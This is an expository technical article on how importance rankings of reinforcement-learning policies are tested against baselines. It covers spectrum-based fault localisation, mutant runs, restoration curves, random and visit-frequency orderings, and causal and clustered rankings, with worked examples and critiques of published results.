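# Baselines for testing importance explanations of reinforcement learning policies

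## What an importance ranking of a policy claims, and why it needs a reference

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program, learns how to act by trying things out and collecting numerical rewards. The agent learns a policy, which is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In most current systems a neural network holds this rule, and an engineer who reads the network's weights learns almost nothing about why the agent took a particular action. One family of explanation methods ranks the parts of the policy by importance, so that a person can look at the few decisions, moments or inputs that matter and skip the rest.

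*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes two practical uses of importance rankings. Engineers restart training from the moments that an explanation marks as critical, and attackers substantially cut an agent's reward by disturbing it at only a tenth of its time steps. A bad ranking can also lead to misplaced confidence in a policy, which *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) names as the main risk of its method.

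A ranking is hard to check because researchers almost never have the correct one. They therefore compare it with a reference ordering made without the method being tested, such as the same states in random order or sorted by how often the agent visited them.

### A grid small enough to work by hand

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses a two-by-two grid with the goal just beyond the top row. The agent starts in either bottom cell with equal probability and can move north, south, east or west. The state is the cell the agent is in, and each move is an action that takes one time step. Every move gives a reward of −1, and the move that reaches the goal adds 10, so the rewards along the best route are −1 and then +9. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards, which is 8 on the best route.

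In general the return from time step *t* counts later rewards at a discount,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 (on this grid it is 1, so nothing shrinks). Chance enters through the starting cell, often through the environment and sometimes through the policy itself. Training therefore aims at the expected return, the average over all the runs that could happen. Two more quantities recur throughout the literature: *V*(*s*), the expected return from state *s* under the policy, and *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows the policy afterwards. The best policy on this grid is to go north, whatever the cell.

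### States, time steps, features

A ranking of states describes the policy as a whole. It means that the agent's decisions in states near the top affect the result more than its decisions in states further down, over the many runs in which those states occur. In practice, the ranking covers only visited states. An agent playing a video game will never see every possible screen, so Pouget and colleagues group similar screens, score the groups that appeared in their runs, and give all others the lowest score by default.

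A ranking of time steps covers one episode. Ranking step 40 above step 12 means claiming that what the agent did at step 40 contributed more to the result of that episode. The agent may have been in the same state at both steps. A state where a mistake would be disastrous will not appear in the ranking if the episode never passed through it. Cheng and colleagues classify both rankings of time steps and rankings of states as "state-level" explanation, which is convenient in a survey but hides that the two need different tests.

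A ranking of input features orders the numbers or pixels the agent observes in a single state by how much each supposedly influenced its action. Researchers often draw the result as a saliency map, an image with the influential regions highlighted. The four-cell grid has two features, the x and y coordinates.

Even for states alone, "matters more" has no single meaning, because it depends on what the agent would have done instead. The classic formula, which Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, trace to work from 2016, takes the gap between the best action and the worst:

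$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

In *Causal policy ranking*, McNamee and Chockler (2021) compare the chosen action with one drawn at random. Pouget and colleagues compare it with a simple default action, such as repeating the previous move, and measure how the swap affects a yes-or-no outcome, for instance whether the run earned more than a set number of points.

These choices change how important a decision appears, even when the policy stays the same. Suppose that an agent walking into a side wall stays put and still loses a point. From the upper-left cell of the grid, going north then returns 9, east or west 8, and south 7. The decision to go north scores 2 if importance is the best return minus the worst, and 1 if it is the return for north minus the average of all four. If the reference is to repeat the previous move, the score is 0, because an agent following the policy has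 just come from below and would go north by default.

### Claims about the action and claims about the reward

Some rankings measure how much each feature affects the agent's actions, while others measure its effect on the return, and a feature's importance can differ between the two. Beechey and colleagues imagine an agent at a junction where left and right are equally good routes. Its policy is to turn left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise, so the sign determines the action but contributes nothing to the return. In a less contrived example, from one cell of another of their grids, knowing the x coordinate raises the probability of the best action more than knowing the y coordinate does. The two coordinates still contribute equally to the return, because knowing x also makes the worst action more likely.

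Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) criticize saliency methods on this ground in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*. A car that steers left by 0.12 and a car that steers left by 0.15 both miss the oncoming vehicle, but a method that tries to reproduce the exact figure may highlight pixels that affect only the second decimal place. Conversely, an agent may move right to catch one ball or to dodge another, and a method that looks only at the action gives both moves the same explanation. They conclude that matching actions explains the neural network and not the agent. That seems too strong, since someone debugging the network may want an explanation of the network. *COOL-MC*, a tool for checking policies, can measure a feature's importance to either the action or the outcome. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies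 with COOL-MC* (2026) measures how often shuffling a feature's values changes the choice of treatment, and also how much removing the feature from the network lowers the patient's probability of survival.

State rankings also differ in whether they make claims about reward or about action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) describes earlier work that counts a state as critical if the action values lie far apart, or if the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action. The first criterion is about reward, while the second is about action, since an agent can strongly favor one action even when the choice doesn't affect reward.

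A ranking can also measure how features affect a prediction of the return, rather than the agent's behaviour or outcomes. On the four-cell grid, Beechey and colleagues applied Shapley values to *Q*. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, credits each feature with its average contribution over all combinations of the others. In a bottom cell, the y coordinate scored −0.5. An observer who knows neither coordinate predicts a return of 8.5, then lowers the prediction to 8 on learning that the agent is in the bottom row. The agent goes north and collects 8 either way, so the score describes only the observer's prediction. For this reason, the longer treatment, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), separates "predictions" from "behaviour" and "outcomes".

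A test of an importance ranking has to measure what the ranking claims. If removing the road sign does not change the return, that refutes a ranking of what the agent needs to do well, but not a ranking of what made the agent turn left.

### Why there is no answer key

Pouget and colleagues call the exact ranking of decisions intractable for all but very simple policies, and McNamee and Chockler agree. Part of the reason is that decisions interact, as a voting example from a 2025 paper by Beechey and colleagues helps show. Three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats in a parliament, so any two of them make a majority. If one party is removed from a unanimous vote, the motion still passes, so removing parties one at a time gives each a score of zero. If two are removed, the motion fails. Similarly, if an agent reaches its goal whenever it gets at least two of three turnings right, getting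 any one of them wrong makes no difference when the other two are right, even though the three decisions together determine whether it succeeds. Shapley values handle the voting case by giving each party a third, but calculating them requires going through the combinations of parties.

The number of subsets doubles with each added item. Ten states have 1,024 subsets, and a seven-by-seven grid in which the agent can face four ways has up to 196 states and about 10<sup>59</sup> subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same exponential growth in computation for input features, though exact computation is still manageable when there are few of them. Beechey and colleagues computed exact values for a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares, which have 65,536 subsets, and about 175,000 states.

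If chance could have decided an episode either way, replaying it once from a given step shows very little, so every estimate needs many replays. *ATLaS* (2025), which concerns training language-model agents on their critical steps, estimates that 2,000 episodes of about 25 steps would take at least 650,000 model calls. That figure matches a single replay from every step (25 + 24 + … + 1 = 325 calls per episode). With few replays, the estimates were 0 for early steps and 1 for later ones, so only a handful of steps were identified as critical.

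Exact rankings can sometimes be computed. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) does this by model checking, a technique that calculates probabilities from a complete mathematical model of the environment. It scores each state by how much the choice of action there can change the probability of staying safe, assuming the safest possible play afterwards. This requires the full model, and model checking is known to scale poorly. The ranking also measures something slightly different from importance to the policy, because it assumes the safest possible play rather than the policy's own. Until the procedure begins to hold the policy's actual decisions fixed, the ranking would be the same for any agent in that environment.

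A ground truth also depends on the definition of importance used. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a ground truth for a toy task in which the agent walks nine steps to a key, picks it up, walks nine more to a door and opens it. A state in this task is critical if adjusting the policy there would improve performance. By that definition, a decision the policy already gets right should score low, no matter how much depends on it, which is close to the opposite of what Pouget and colleagues want to find.

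### Plausible pictures and good scores

When no correct ranking is known, readers may judge a ranking by whether it looks right. Pouget and colleagues rank states with spectrum-based fault localisation (SBFL), a software-testing method that scores parts of a program by how closely their use is associated with failed runs. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, their figure shows high scores for states in which the pole is close to falling. In a small maze, turns score higher than straight stretches.

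Both pictures are weaker evidence than they look. The pole is upright most of the time, so ranking rare states first would probably produce a similar picture. In the maze, the default action was to repeat the previous move, which the policy does anyway on a straight stretch. Marking every state in which the agent changes its action would therefore also pick out the turns, without any fault localisation.

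Numerical results are also hard to interpret without a reference. Pouget and colleagues test a ranking with pruned policies, which keep the original decisions in the top-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. In the Atari game BattleZone, the SBFL ranking recovered 90% of the original reward with a pruned policy that followed the original in 84% of its steps. Judging that 84% requires knowing what a useless ranking needs, and a random ranking also needed 84%. But SBFL needed to keep the original decisions in only 30% of states, while the random ranking needed 86%. The comparison therefore showed that, in this game, SBFL did better than chance when measured by the share of states but not by the share of steps.

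Clifford and colleagues rank whole episodes by the average importance of their steps. They compare six importance formulas with one another but include no randomly chosen episodes, so their results don't show how any formula compares with random selection. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the top five episodes under their new formula had an average reward of 207, against 117 under the classic formula. All five of the classic formula's episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit, which the researchers interpret as failed or meandering attempts. Five random episodes from the same collection might have had a higher average reward than those five, in which case part of the new formula's lead is due to the classic formula doing worse than chance.

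### Three things called a baseline

Pouget and colleagues use "baseline" to mean a reference ordering, in their case a ranking by visit frequency. Readers will see the same word used with two unrelated meanings.

In work on input features, "baseline" often means a replacement value. To measure what a feature does, a method has to remove it and put something in its place, such as a black pixel, an average, or a value from another state. Beechey and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent that never saw a fixed placeholder in training may not treat it as "missing". A poor replacement value can distort a feature ranking, and even a good one doesn't show whether the ranking is better than chance.

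The other meaning belongs to training. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions that led to high returns, and their estimates are noisy. The standard remedy subtracts from the return a number *b*(*s*) that depends on the state but not on the action:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\,\bigl(G - b(s)\bigr)\right].$$

The subtracted term averages to zero because the action probabilities always sum to one. A sensible choice, such as *V*(*s*), reduces the noise without changing the average direction of learning. This baseline is unrelated to whether an explanation is good.

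### What a reference ordering can settle

None of these comparisons can show that a ranking is true. Comparison with a random ranking is the most basic check, and shows whether the method has found anything the test can detect. Comparison with a trivial rule such as visit frequency is stricter, because a ranking can contain real information and still add nothing to a simple count. Pouget and colleagues used both baselines, and chose visit frequency partly because they knew of no earlier method with the same aim.

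When a new method is compared with an earlier one, a tie shows that the new ranking is good only if the earlier one is. McNamee and Chockler compared their causal ranking with SBFL in twenty small grids containing lava and found the two about equal. SBFL had beaten a random ranking in MiniGrid, the same family of grids, needing 49% of the original states where the random ranking needed 99%. But those grids had walls instead of lava, and the default action was to repeat the previous move, whereas McNamee and Chockler replaced decisions with random actions. Pouget and colleagues found that switching to random actions made little difference in most of the games they tried, so SBFL's advantage over a random ranking may well carry over. Running a random ranking in the same lava grids would have tested that directly.

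## Testing a ranking by replacing decisions with a default action

SBFL outperformed a random ranking in MiniGrid in a two-stage test. Researchers first run the agent many times, replacing some of its decisions with a default action, and rank the states by how those runs turn out. They then use the ranking and the same default action to build simpler policies, and measure how much reward these policies earn. The default action therefore affects both the ranking and the test of the ranking.

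### Grouping states and replacing decisions

The method needs states that recur across runs, so Pouget and colleagues group similar screens. For Atari games, they crop the border, enlarge important objects such as the player's character, convert the image to greyscale, shrink it to 18 by 14 pixels and reduce it to nine brightness levels. That still leaves 9<sup>252</sup>, or about 10<sup>240</sup>, possible images. In MiniGrid, where the agent sees only a cone in front of it, they use the agent's view unchanged.

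CartPole states are grouped by rounding the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole, then dropping the minus signs. The signs are dropped because a pole leaning left poses the same problem as one leaning right, but this symmetry holds only if all four signs flip together. Dropping each sign separately groups a pole that leans right and is falling further with one that leans right and is swinging back up. The ranking has to give both the same score, even though the agent's decision may matter much more in one case than in the other.

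Next come the mutant runs, a name borrowed from software testing for runs with deliberate changes. When the agent enters a state for the first time in a run, the program makes a random draw. With probability μ, the mutation rate, the state joins the set *S*<sub>M</sub> of replaced states and the agent takes the default action there. Otherwise the agent follows its policy. If it comes back to the state later in the same run, the earlier draw still applies. The agent therefore acts according to

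$$\pi_{S_M}(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } s \notin S_M \\ d & \text{if } s \in S_M \end{cases}$$

where π is the original policy and *d* the default action. Drawing on arrival means that the program never wastes a replacement on a state the agent does not reach.

If μ is too high, nearly every run fails, and if it is too low, the program replaces too few states for the results to be informative. Pouget and colleagues chose 0.2 for MiniGrid and the Atari games and 0.4 for CartPole. They used 5,000 runs each for MiniGrid and CartPole. For each Atari game, they report 1,000 runs in their list of settings but 500 in their section on computing requirements. The policy needs no retraining, and computing a ranking took 10 to 36 minutes.

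Every run then counts as a pass or a fail. A MiniGrid run passes with a reward of at least 0.8, compared with the trained agent's average of 0.88, and a CartPole run passes if the pole stays up for all 200 steps. SBFL works best with a balanced mix of passes and fails, so the researchers adjusted the threshold by hand to get that balance. The threshold also limits which decisions can rank as important. If the agent reaches a state only after it has earned enough to pass, its decision there cannot change whether the run passes, even if it would earn many more points.

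Most of the thresholds that Pouget and colleagues list for the Atari games are zero, including the one for Breakout. A Breakout score cannot fall below zero, so every run would pass and SBFL would have no failing runs to use. An earlier version of the paper has a threshold of 19 for an agent that averaged 23, which makes more sense. The zeros may be misprints or refer to some other scale, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose new thresholds.

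### Four counts and a score

For each state, the program looks at the runs in which the agent visited it and keeps four counts. In software testing, *e* marks tests that executed a given line of code and *n* marks tests that did not, while *p* and *f* stand for pass and fail. A line that many failing tests execute and few passing tests execute is a likely place for the bug. Pouget and colleagues take four formulas from that field:

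$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{a_{ef}}{\sqrt{(a_{ef}+a_{nf})(a_{ef}+a_{ep})}}$$

$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{\dfrac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}}{\dfrac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}+\dfrac{a_{ep}}{a_{ep}+a_{np}}}$$

$$\text{Zoltar} = \frac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}+a_{ep}+\dfrac{10000\,a_{nf}\,a_{ep}}{a_{ef}}}$$

$$\text{Wong-II} = a_{ef}-a_{ep}$$

Here *a*<sub>ef</sub> is the number of failing runs in which the state was "executed", and the other three counts follow the same pattern. The highest-scoring states come first in the ranking.

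The method is meant to find states where taking the default action makes the agent fail, so replacing the policy's decision in a state should correspond to executing a faulty line of code. But Pouget and colleagues define *e* as the runs in which the agent kept the policy's action, and McNamee and Chockler repeat that definition. With *e* defined this way, the formulas give the highest scores to states where following the policy is associated with failure. Pruned policies would then discard the most useful decisions first, which is hard to reconcile with the results, where using the policy's actions in the top-ranked states restores much of the reward. The method's aim and these results suggest that "executed" most likely means "replaced", but anyone reimplementing the method should check this against the code that Pouget and colleagues released.

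Suppose the agent visits states A and B in each of 100 runs, and the program replaces the decision at each state in 20 of those runs.

| State | Replaced, failed | Replaced, passed | Kept, failed | Kept, passed | Tarantula score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 2 | 20 | 60 | 0.94 |
| B | 8 | 12 | 30 | 50 | 0.52 |

For state A, the program replaced the decision in 18 of the 38 failing runs (0.474) and in 2 of the 62 passing runs (0.032). The score is 0.474 / (0.474 + 0.032) = 0.94. For state B, the two shares are 0.211 and 0.194, which gives 0.52. A score of 0.5 means that replacement was equally common in passing and failing runs. B's score is close to that, so its decision hardly matters. If "executed" means "kept", as printed, A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.49, and the order reverses.

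All four formulas rank A above B, but they treat rare states differently. For example, the agent might visit a state C in only ten runs. The program replaces the decision in two of them, and both fail. It keeps the decision in the other eight, and two fail. Tarantula gives C the maximum score of 1.0, ahead of A, because no passing run had a replacement there. Wong-II subtracts raw counts, so it gives A a score of 16 and C only 2. Because the formulas can disagree like this, Pouget and colleagues combine them by reporting the best of the four at each point.

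A mutant run replaces several decisions at once, so the counts also reflect some interactions that one-at-a-time tests miss. In the earlier example, the agent needs two of three turnings right. If the default action is always the wrong turn and the mutation rate is 0.2, a run that replaces a given turning fails 36% of the time, because one of the other two is often wrong as well. A run that keeps that turning fails only 4% of the time. Over many runs, each turning gets a Tarantula score of about 0.83.

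### The restoration curve

To test the ranking, the researchers build a pruned policy that keeps the original decisions only in the top fraction *r* of the visited states. They run it for 100 episodes in MiniGrid and CartPole and for 50 in the Atari games, then raise *r* and repeat. The restoration curve plots the reward against the share of original decisions, counted either by states or by the steps in which the agent follows its original policy. If the ranking is good, the reward rises while that share is still small.

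Restoring another decision can lower the reward, because it can send the agent down a path where the following decisions are still defaults. Pouget and colleagues therefore plot the best reward reached with a given share of decisions or fewer. If one policy recovers 70% of the reward with 30% of the states restored and another recovers 60% with 35%, the curve shows 70% at both points.

That makes sense for someone looking for the smallest policy that works. It is less suitable for judging a ranking, because the curve can never fall, so readers cannot see how often restoring a supposedly important state lowered performance. The rule also favours lucky results, since each Atari point is an average over only 50 episodes and the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high. The reference orderings benefit too, but a ranking whose results fluctuate gains more than one whose results rise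 steadily.

At the left end of the curve, where *r* is 0, the agent takes the default action in every state. If the default is to repeat the previous action, the agent does the same thing throughout, though the published formula does not specify which action it repeats on the first step. The reward at this end is what the agent earns without making any decisions of its own. If that reward is already high, restoring the decisions ranked most important can add little.

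At the right end, the agent follows its policy in every visited state. At each end, all rankings of the same visited states produce the same pruned policy, so rankings can differ only in between.

### States without a rank

The right end often falls short of the original policy, because the agent still takes the default action in any state that did not come up in the mutant runs. McNamee and Chockler also replace decisions in such states, even at 100%.

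In Boxing, restoring the policy's actions in every ranked state brought the agent back to only 30% of its original performance. Pouget and colleagues explain that the agent kept meeting states that had not appeared during the ranking, so it mostly took default actions. Default actions probably make this problem worse, since they can take the agent somewhere it would not normally go, where it is even less likely to find a ranked state. In Alien, neither SBFL nor a random ranking recovered half the reward. This is not evidence against the order of either ranking, because even the correct order would give the same reward once every ranked state was restored.

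Pouget and colleagues suggest three remedies: collecting more runs, using coarser groups, or letting the agent follow its original policy in states without a rank. They tried coarser groups in Breakout, grouping states only by the positions of the ball and the paddle, rounded to the nearest ten pixels. In their early experiments, the agent never got back to 90% of its original reward with the standard grouping, but with the coarser one it did so while following its policy in 51% of steps.

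Changing the groups also changes what the percentages mean. In the later Breakout experiments, SBFL recovered half the reward with 10% of the states under the standard grouping and 40% under the coarse one. The coarse grouping looked better when counted by steps, at 41% compared with 54% for the standard grouping. So a claim that an agent needs only a tenth of its decisions depends on how the researchers grouped the states and cannot be compared with a figure from another grouping.

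Following the original policy in unranked states would bring the right end of the curve back to full performance. But in a game like Boxing, where unranked states are common, the pruned policy at the left end would still make many of the original decisions, even with no ranked decisions restored. Every ranking, including a random one, would then look better, and the differences between rankings would shrink.

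### Putting rewards on one scale

A raw score of 10,000 would be poor in one Atari game and excellent in another. Pouget and colleagues therefore adjust each game's scores using the reward of an agent that acts at random:

$$\text{recovered performance} = 100 \times \frac{\text{pruned} - \text{random}}{\text{original} - \text{random}}.$$

The scale runs from 0% for random play to 100% for the original agent. In Atlantis, random play earns 7,950 points and the trained agent earns 14,170. A pruned policy that earns 10,000 points would have 71% of the trained agent's score but only 33% of its improvement over random play. In MiniGrid and CartPole, the lowest possible reward is zero, so the researchers report the percentage of the original reward.

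When random play beats the trained policy, the formula gives higher percentages to pruned policies with lower scores. In Asteroids, the trained policy averages 301 points and random play 564, so the denominator is −263. A pruned policy that scores 700, better than both, would get −52%, while one that scores 100 would get 176%. Asteroids appears in the list of trained agents but not in the results for recovering half the reward, and the formula could not have produced a meaningful figure for it.

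A small gap between the trained agent's score and that of random play is also a problem. In IceHockey, the trained agent averages 0.2 and random play −2.0, so a difference of 0.22 goals per game changes the result by ten percentage points. In DemonAttack, the gap is 42.5 points, between 91 and 133.5. With 50 episodes per pruned policy, chance alone may move the curve noticeably in such games. Their results deserve less weight than those from games like Qbert, where the trained agent scores 7,620 points and random play about 100.

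Zero on this scale corresponds to random play, while the left end of the curve usually shows an agent that repeats one action, which may score higher or lower. If the scale used the reward at the left end in place of the random agent's, every curve would start at zero. The percentages would then show how much of the loss caused by the default action a ranking had recovered, which is closer to what the test is meant to measure.

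### How the default action defines importance

In this method, a decision matters if the default action would have been worse. Whether it matters therefore depends on the default, as it did for the decision to go north on the four-cell grid. Pouget and colleagues leave the choice of default to the user, who could even pick a second trained policy. They expect random actions to work less well than a default suited to the task, but see a use for them when no natural default exists.

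The random default also stays fixed for each state: the program draws an action the first time it replaces the policy's decision there and reuses it whenever the agent returns. How much the default disrupts the policy depends on the number of available actions. CartPole has two, so the draw has a 50% chance of matching any given choice by the policy. In a game with many actions, it would rarely match.

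Pouget and colleagues tested both defaults in 19 environments and judged that the choice did not affect their conclusions. For the SBFL ranking, the figures below show the percentage of steps in which the agent had to follow its original policy to recover half the reward. They also show how much the percentage needed for 90% recovery changed when the default was random actions instead of repeated ones.

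| Environment | Half the reward, repeating the previous action | Half the reward, acting at random | Change at 90% of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 87% | 89% | 0 points |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 25% | −4 points |
| Phoenix | 50% | 45% | −26 points |
| CartPole | 13% | 39% | +39 points |
| Breakout | 54% | 65% | +41 points |
| Pong | 33% | 64% | +54 points |
| Berzerk | 74% | 85% | never reached 90% |
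| Qbert | 78% | 78% | never reached 90% |
| Riverraid | 82% | 75% | never reached 90% |

With repeated actions as the default, the agent got back to 90% of its reward in 15 of the 19 environments. In eight of those 15, switching the default to random actions changed the result by more than ten points or kept the agent from reaching 90%.

The paper's summary understates how much the choice mattered. For recovering half the reward, its column of changes in steps repeats the column of changes in states from Assault onwards. It lists a change of 8 points for Assault, but the share of steps rose by 28 points, from 57% to 85%. Recalculated from the original results, the change exceeds ten points or ends in failure in 12 of 18 environments, compared with only five in the printed column.

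With random actions as the default, SBFL still needed a smaller share of the states than a random ranking did in all 17 environments where it recovered half the reward. The results by share of steps are weaker. In Pong, SBFL's lead over a random ranking at half the reward shrank from nine points to one, and at 90% the random ranking did better. The choice of default therefore affects the size of SBFL's advantage and the number of decisions an agent seems to need, but not the finding that SBFL beats a random ranking by share of states.

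These comparisons also don't show whether the two defaults rank the same states highest. Changing the default changes both the ranking and the pruned policies, so either could cause a shift in the curve. To separate these effects, one could make a ranking with repeated actions and test it with random ones, then do the reverse. If a ranking did well under both defaults, the claim that its top states matter in general would be much stronger.

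In CartPole, the grouping of states may be part of the problem. Pouget and colleagues point out that their grouping would not suit a default such as "move right", which saves a pole leaning one way but topples a pole leaning the other. A random action drawn once and reused for the whole group would likewise push in one direction for the rest of the run. The effect should cancel out over many runs, but within each run it could make the default unusually harmful.

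Pouget and colleagues also checked the CartPole ranking without using pruned policies. They compared the trained agent, which averages the maximum reward of 200, with an agent that averages 97 because they stopped its training early. The two agents chose the same action 80% of the time in the top-ranked tenth of states and about 64% of the time overall. The researchers take this to mean that the weaker agent had already learned the most important decisions and still needed fine-tuning elsewhere.

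That explanation is hard to reconcile with the ranking. If the weaker agent gets most of the important decisions right, it must lose much of the 103 points in low-ranked states, or through the fifth of top decisions where the agents disagree. A simpler explanation for the agreement is that the right push is obvious when the pole is about to fall, so even a half-trained agent finds it. The result shows that the top states differ from the rest in some way, but not that they matter more for the reward.

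### Decisions that matter together

McNamee and Chockler's causal ranking uses the random default but drops the pass-or-fail threshold. They define the effect of taking action *a* in state *s* at step *t* as

$$C(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_0 \mid a \text{ at step } t\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[G_0 \mid \text{random action at step } t\right],$$

the expected return from the start of the episode if the agent takes *a* at that step, minus the average return if it acts at random there and follows its policy at every other step. This keeps the information that a threshold throws away, such as the difference between barely passing and doing very well. But the definition changes only one decision at a time. In the example of the three turnings, each would score zero. McNamee and Chockler acknowledge the limitation and leave combinations of decisions for future work.

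Levin and Chockler (2023), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, doubt that a single state can have much importance in a complex environment, so they rank clusters of states. Their program still creates mutant runs, but it repeats each set of replacements several times and averages the reward to reduce the effect of luck. It also uses two mutation rates. When the rate is above one half and a run succeeds, the program records the states where it kept the agent's decisions. When the rate is below one half and a run fails, it records the states where it replaced them.

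The higher replacement rate addresses a mismatch between training and testing in the original method. In Atari games, SBFL learns from runs in which the agent still makes about 80% of the decisions itself, but the early part of a restoration curve tests the ranking with the default action in most states. A decision that is vital when the rest of the policy is intact can be useless when the agent takes the default action almost everywhere else.

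To find the clusters, the program turns each recorded set into a list of numbers. With *R* as the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, a kept state gets *R*² and a replaced state gets *R*² − 1. The value is therefore strongly positive when a state is kept and the reward is high, and strongly negative when a state is replaced and the reward is low. The program then reduces the weight of states that appear in many sets. It uses principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding quantities that vary together, to cluster states that tend to have large values in the same sets. Finally, the program runs the agent with only one cluster's decisions intact at a time and ranks the clusters by the reward the agent earns.

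In the Atari games Bowling and Krull, all three versions of this method recovered most of the reward with a smaller share of the states than SBFL. In Krull, the version built from successful runs also did best by share of steps. Levin and Chockler suggest that Krull has a set of states that matter little individually but a lot together. They selected these two games because the games seemed to suit the method best. They report that in many other games the method beat either SBFL or the visit-frequency ranking, but not both.

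The comparison with SBFL is also flawed, because the last step of the clustering method ranks clusters by the reward of a pruned policy, which is almost exactly what the restoration curve measures. SBFL ranks states without testing any pruned policy. Clustering may therefore have done better because it finds decisions that work together, or because its ranking was based on nearly the same measurement used to evaluate it. Comparing it with a random ranking of single states cannot distinguish between these explanations. The right baseline would be random clusters of the same size, ranked in the same way, which Levin and Chockler did not include.

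## Random ranking of the visited states

To make a random ranking, Pouget and colleagues give each visited state a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then sort the states by that number. Ties almost never happen, so every order is equally likely and the top *k* states are a random selection of *k* visited states. Each state gets its number only once, so a state in the top tenth is also in the top fifth, as in any other ranking.

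The test differs from that of the SBFL ranking only in the order of the states. The pruned policies use the same list of visited states and the same default action, keep the same number of decisions and play the same number of evaluation episodes. Reward usually rises as a pruned policy keeps more of the agent's decisions, whatever their order, and the random ranking measures how much of the rise comes from the number of decisions alone.

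### Ten states, three of which matter

Suppose that an episode passes through ten states once each, whatever the agent does. The agent succeeds only if it keeps the policy's decision in three particular states. A perfect ranking puts those three first, so it needs three decisions. With a random ranking, the probability that the top *k* states include all three is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{7}{k-3}}{\binom{10}{k}} = \frac{k(k-1)(k-2)}{720}.$$

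| Decisions kept | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, random ranking | 0.008 | 0.083 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Chance of success, perfect ranking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When three of the ten visited states are vital, a random ranking includes all three after 8.25 states on average. The vital states split the other seven into four groups: those before the first vital state, those in the two gaps between vital states, and those after the last. Each group has 7/4 = 1.75 states on average, so the last vital state's average position is 10 − 1.75 = 8.25.

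The test gives little credit for a ranking that is partly right. A method that puts one vital state first and orders the other nine at random needs 7.67 states on average. If it puts two vital states first and orders the rest at random, it still needs 6.5. The number drops to three only if it puts all three first. A method that puts two of the three first and the third last needs all ten states, which is worse than chance.

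### Which states to include

A random ranking of every possible state would be far too easy to beat. An Atari game has about 10<sup>240</sup> possible images, so a random selection would almost never include one that the agent encounters.

Extending the ten-state example with just ten states that never occur distorts the comparison. A random order of all twenty needs 15.75 states on average to include the three vital ones, up from 8.25, while the perfect ranking still needs three. Reporting shares instead of counts doesn't solve the problem, because the random order needs about 80% of the list in both cases, while the perfect ranking's share falls from 30% to 15%. The gap grows even though neither ranking orders the states that occur any better or worse than before.

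Restricting the draw to visited states removes most of this padding, but probably not all, because the mutant runs also add states that the agent would not normally reach. A state visited in one of 5,000 runs is as likely to rank high as one visited in all of them. If the agent never returns to the rare state, restoring the policy's decision there has no effect.

Pranger and colleagues had good reason to include every state, because they wanted to know whether the policy was safe from each possible starting point. In a slippery grid with 196 states, their program looked up the policy's decisions in up to ten of the highest-ranked states, fixed those decisions in the model, and ranked the states again. After looking up 33 decisions, it had classified 145 states as safe and 51 as unsafe. For comparison, they kept the model checking but chose the states at random. This version needed the policy's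 decisions in almost all states, on average over ten repetitions.

Random ranking is a well-matched baseline except in one respect. The ranked version skipped states with scores close to zero, where the choice of action hardly affects safety, while the random version seems to have drawn from all states. Choosing at random from only the remaining states would show how much the order adds. In their largest experiment, on the Atari game Skiing, Pranger and colleagues compared their method only with random test runs that involved no model checking, so any advantage there could come from the model as well as from the ranking.

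### Why not flip a coin at every step?

Another option is to skip the ranking and flip a weighted coin at every time step, so that the agent follows its policy on, say, half of the steps. But the agent would then treat the same state differently from one visit to the next, which no pruned policy does.

Suppose the agent visits a state ten times in an episode and has to make the right decision every time. If a fair coin is flipped at each visit, the agent succeeds in one of 1,024 episodes on average. A random ranking that keeps half of the states has a one in two chance of keeping this one, and if it does, the agent makes all ten decisions correctly. If one right decision is enough, the agent almost always succeeds with the coin, but still only half the time with the random ranking. Coin flips can therefore be much easier or much harder to beat than a random ranking, depending on the task.

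Consistency can matter a lot in MiniGrid. If an agent moves forward until it faces a wall, and the ranking has dropped its decision in that state, the default action is to move forward again. The agent's view doesn't change, so it keeps walking into the wall until the episode ends after 322 steps. If a coin flip at each step determined whether to drop the decision, the agent would soon turn away.

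### SBFL against a random ranking

The 2021 version of *Ranking Policy Decisions* reports, for each ranking, the share of visited states in which the original policy had to be restored before the agent regained 90% or 50% of its original performance. The table shows some of the results for agents that repeated their previous action by default.

| Environment | SBFL, 90% | Random, 90% | SBFL, 50% | Random, 50% |
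|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 35% | 85% |
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 6% | 46% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 10% | 50% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 10% | 82% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 19% | 64% |
| Riverraid | 95% | 100% | 38% | 85% |
| IceHockey | 65% | never | 20% | 74% |
| BankHeist | never | never | 35% | 91% |
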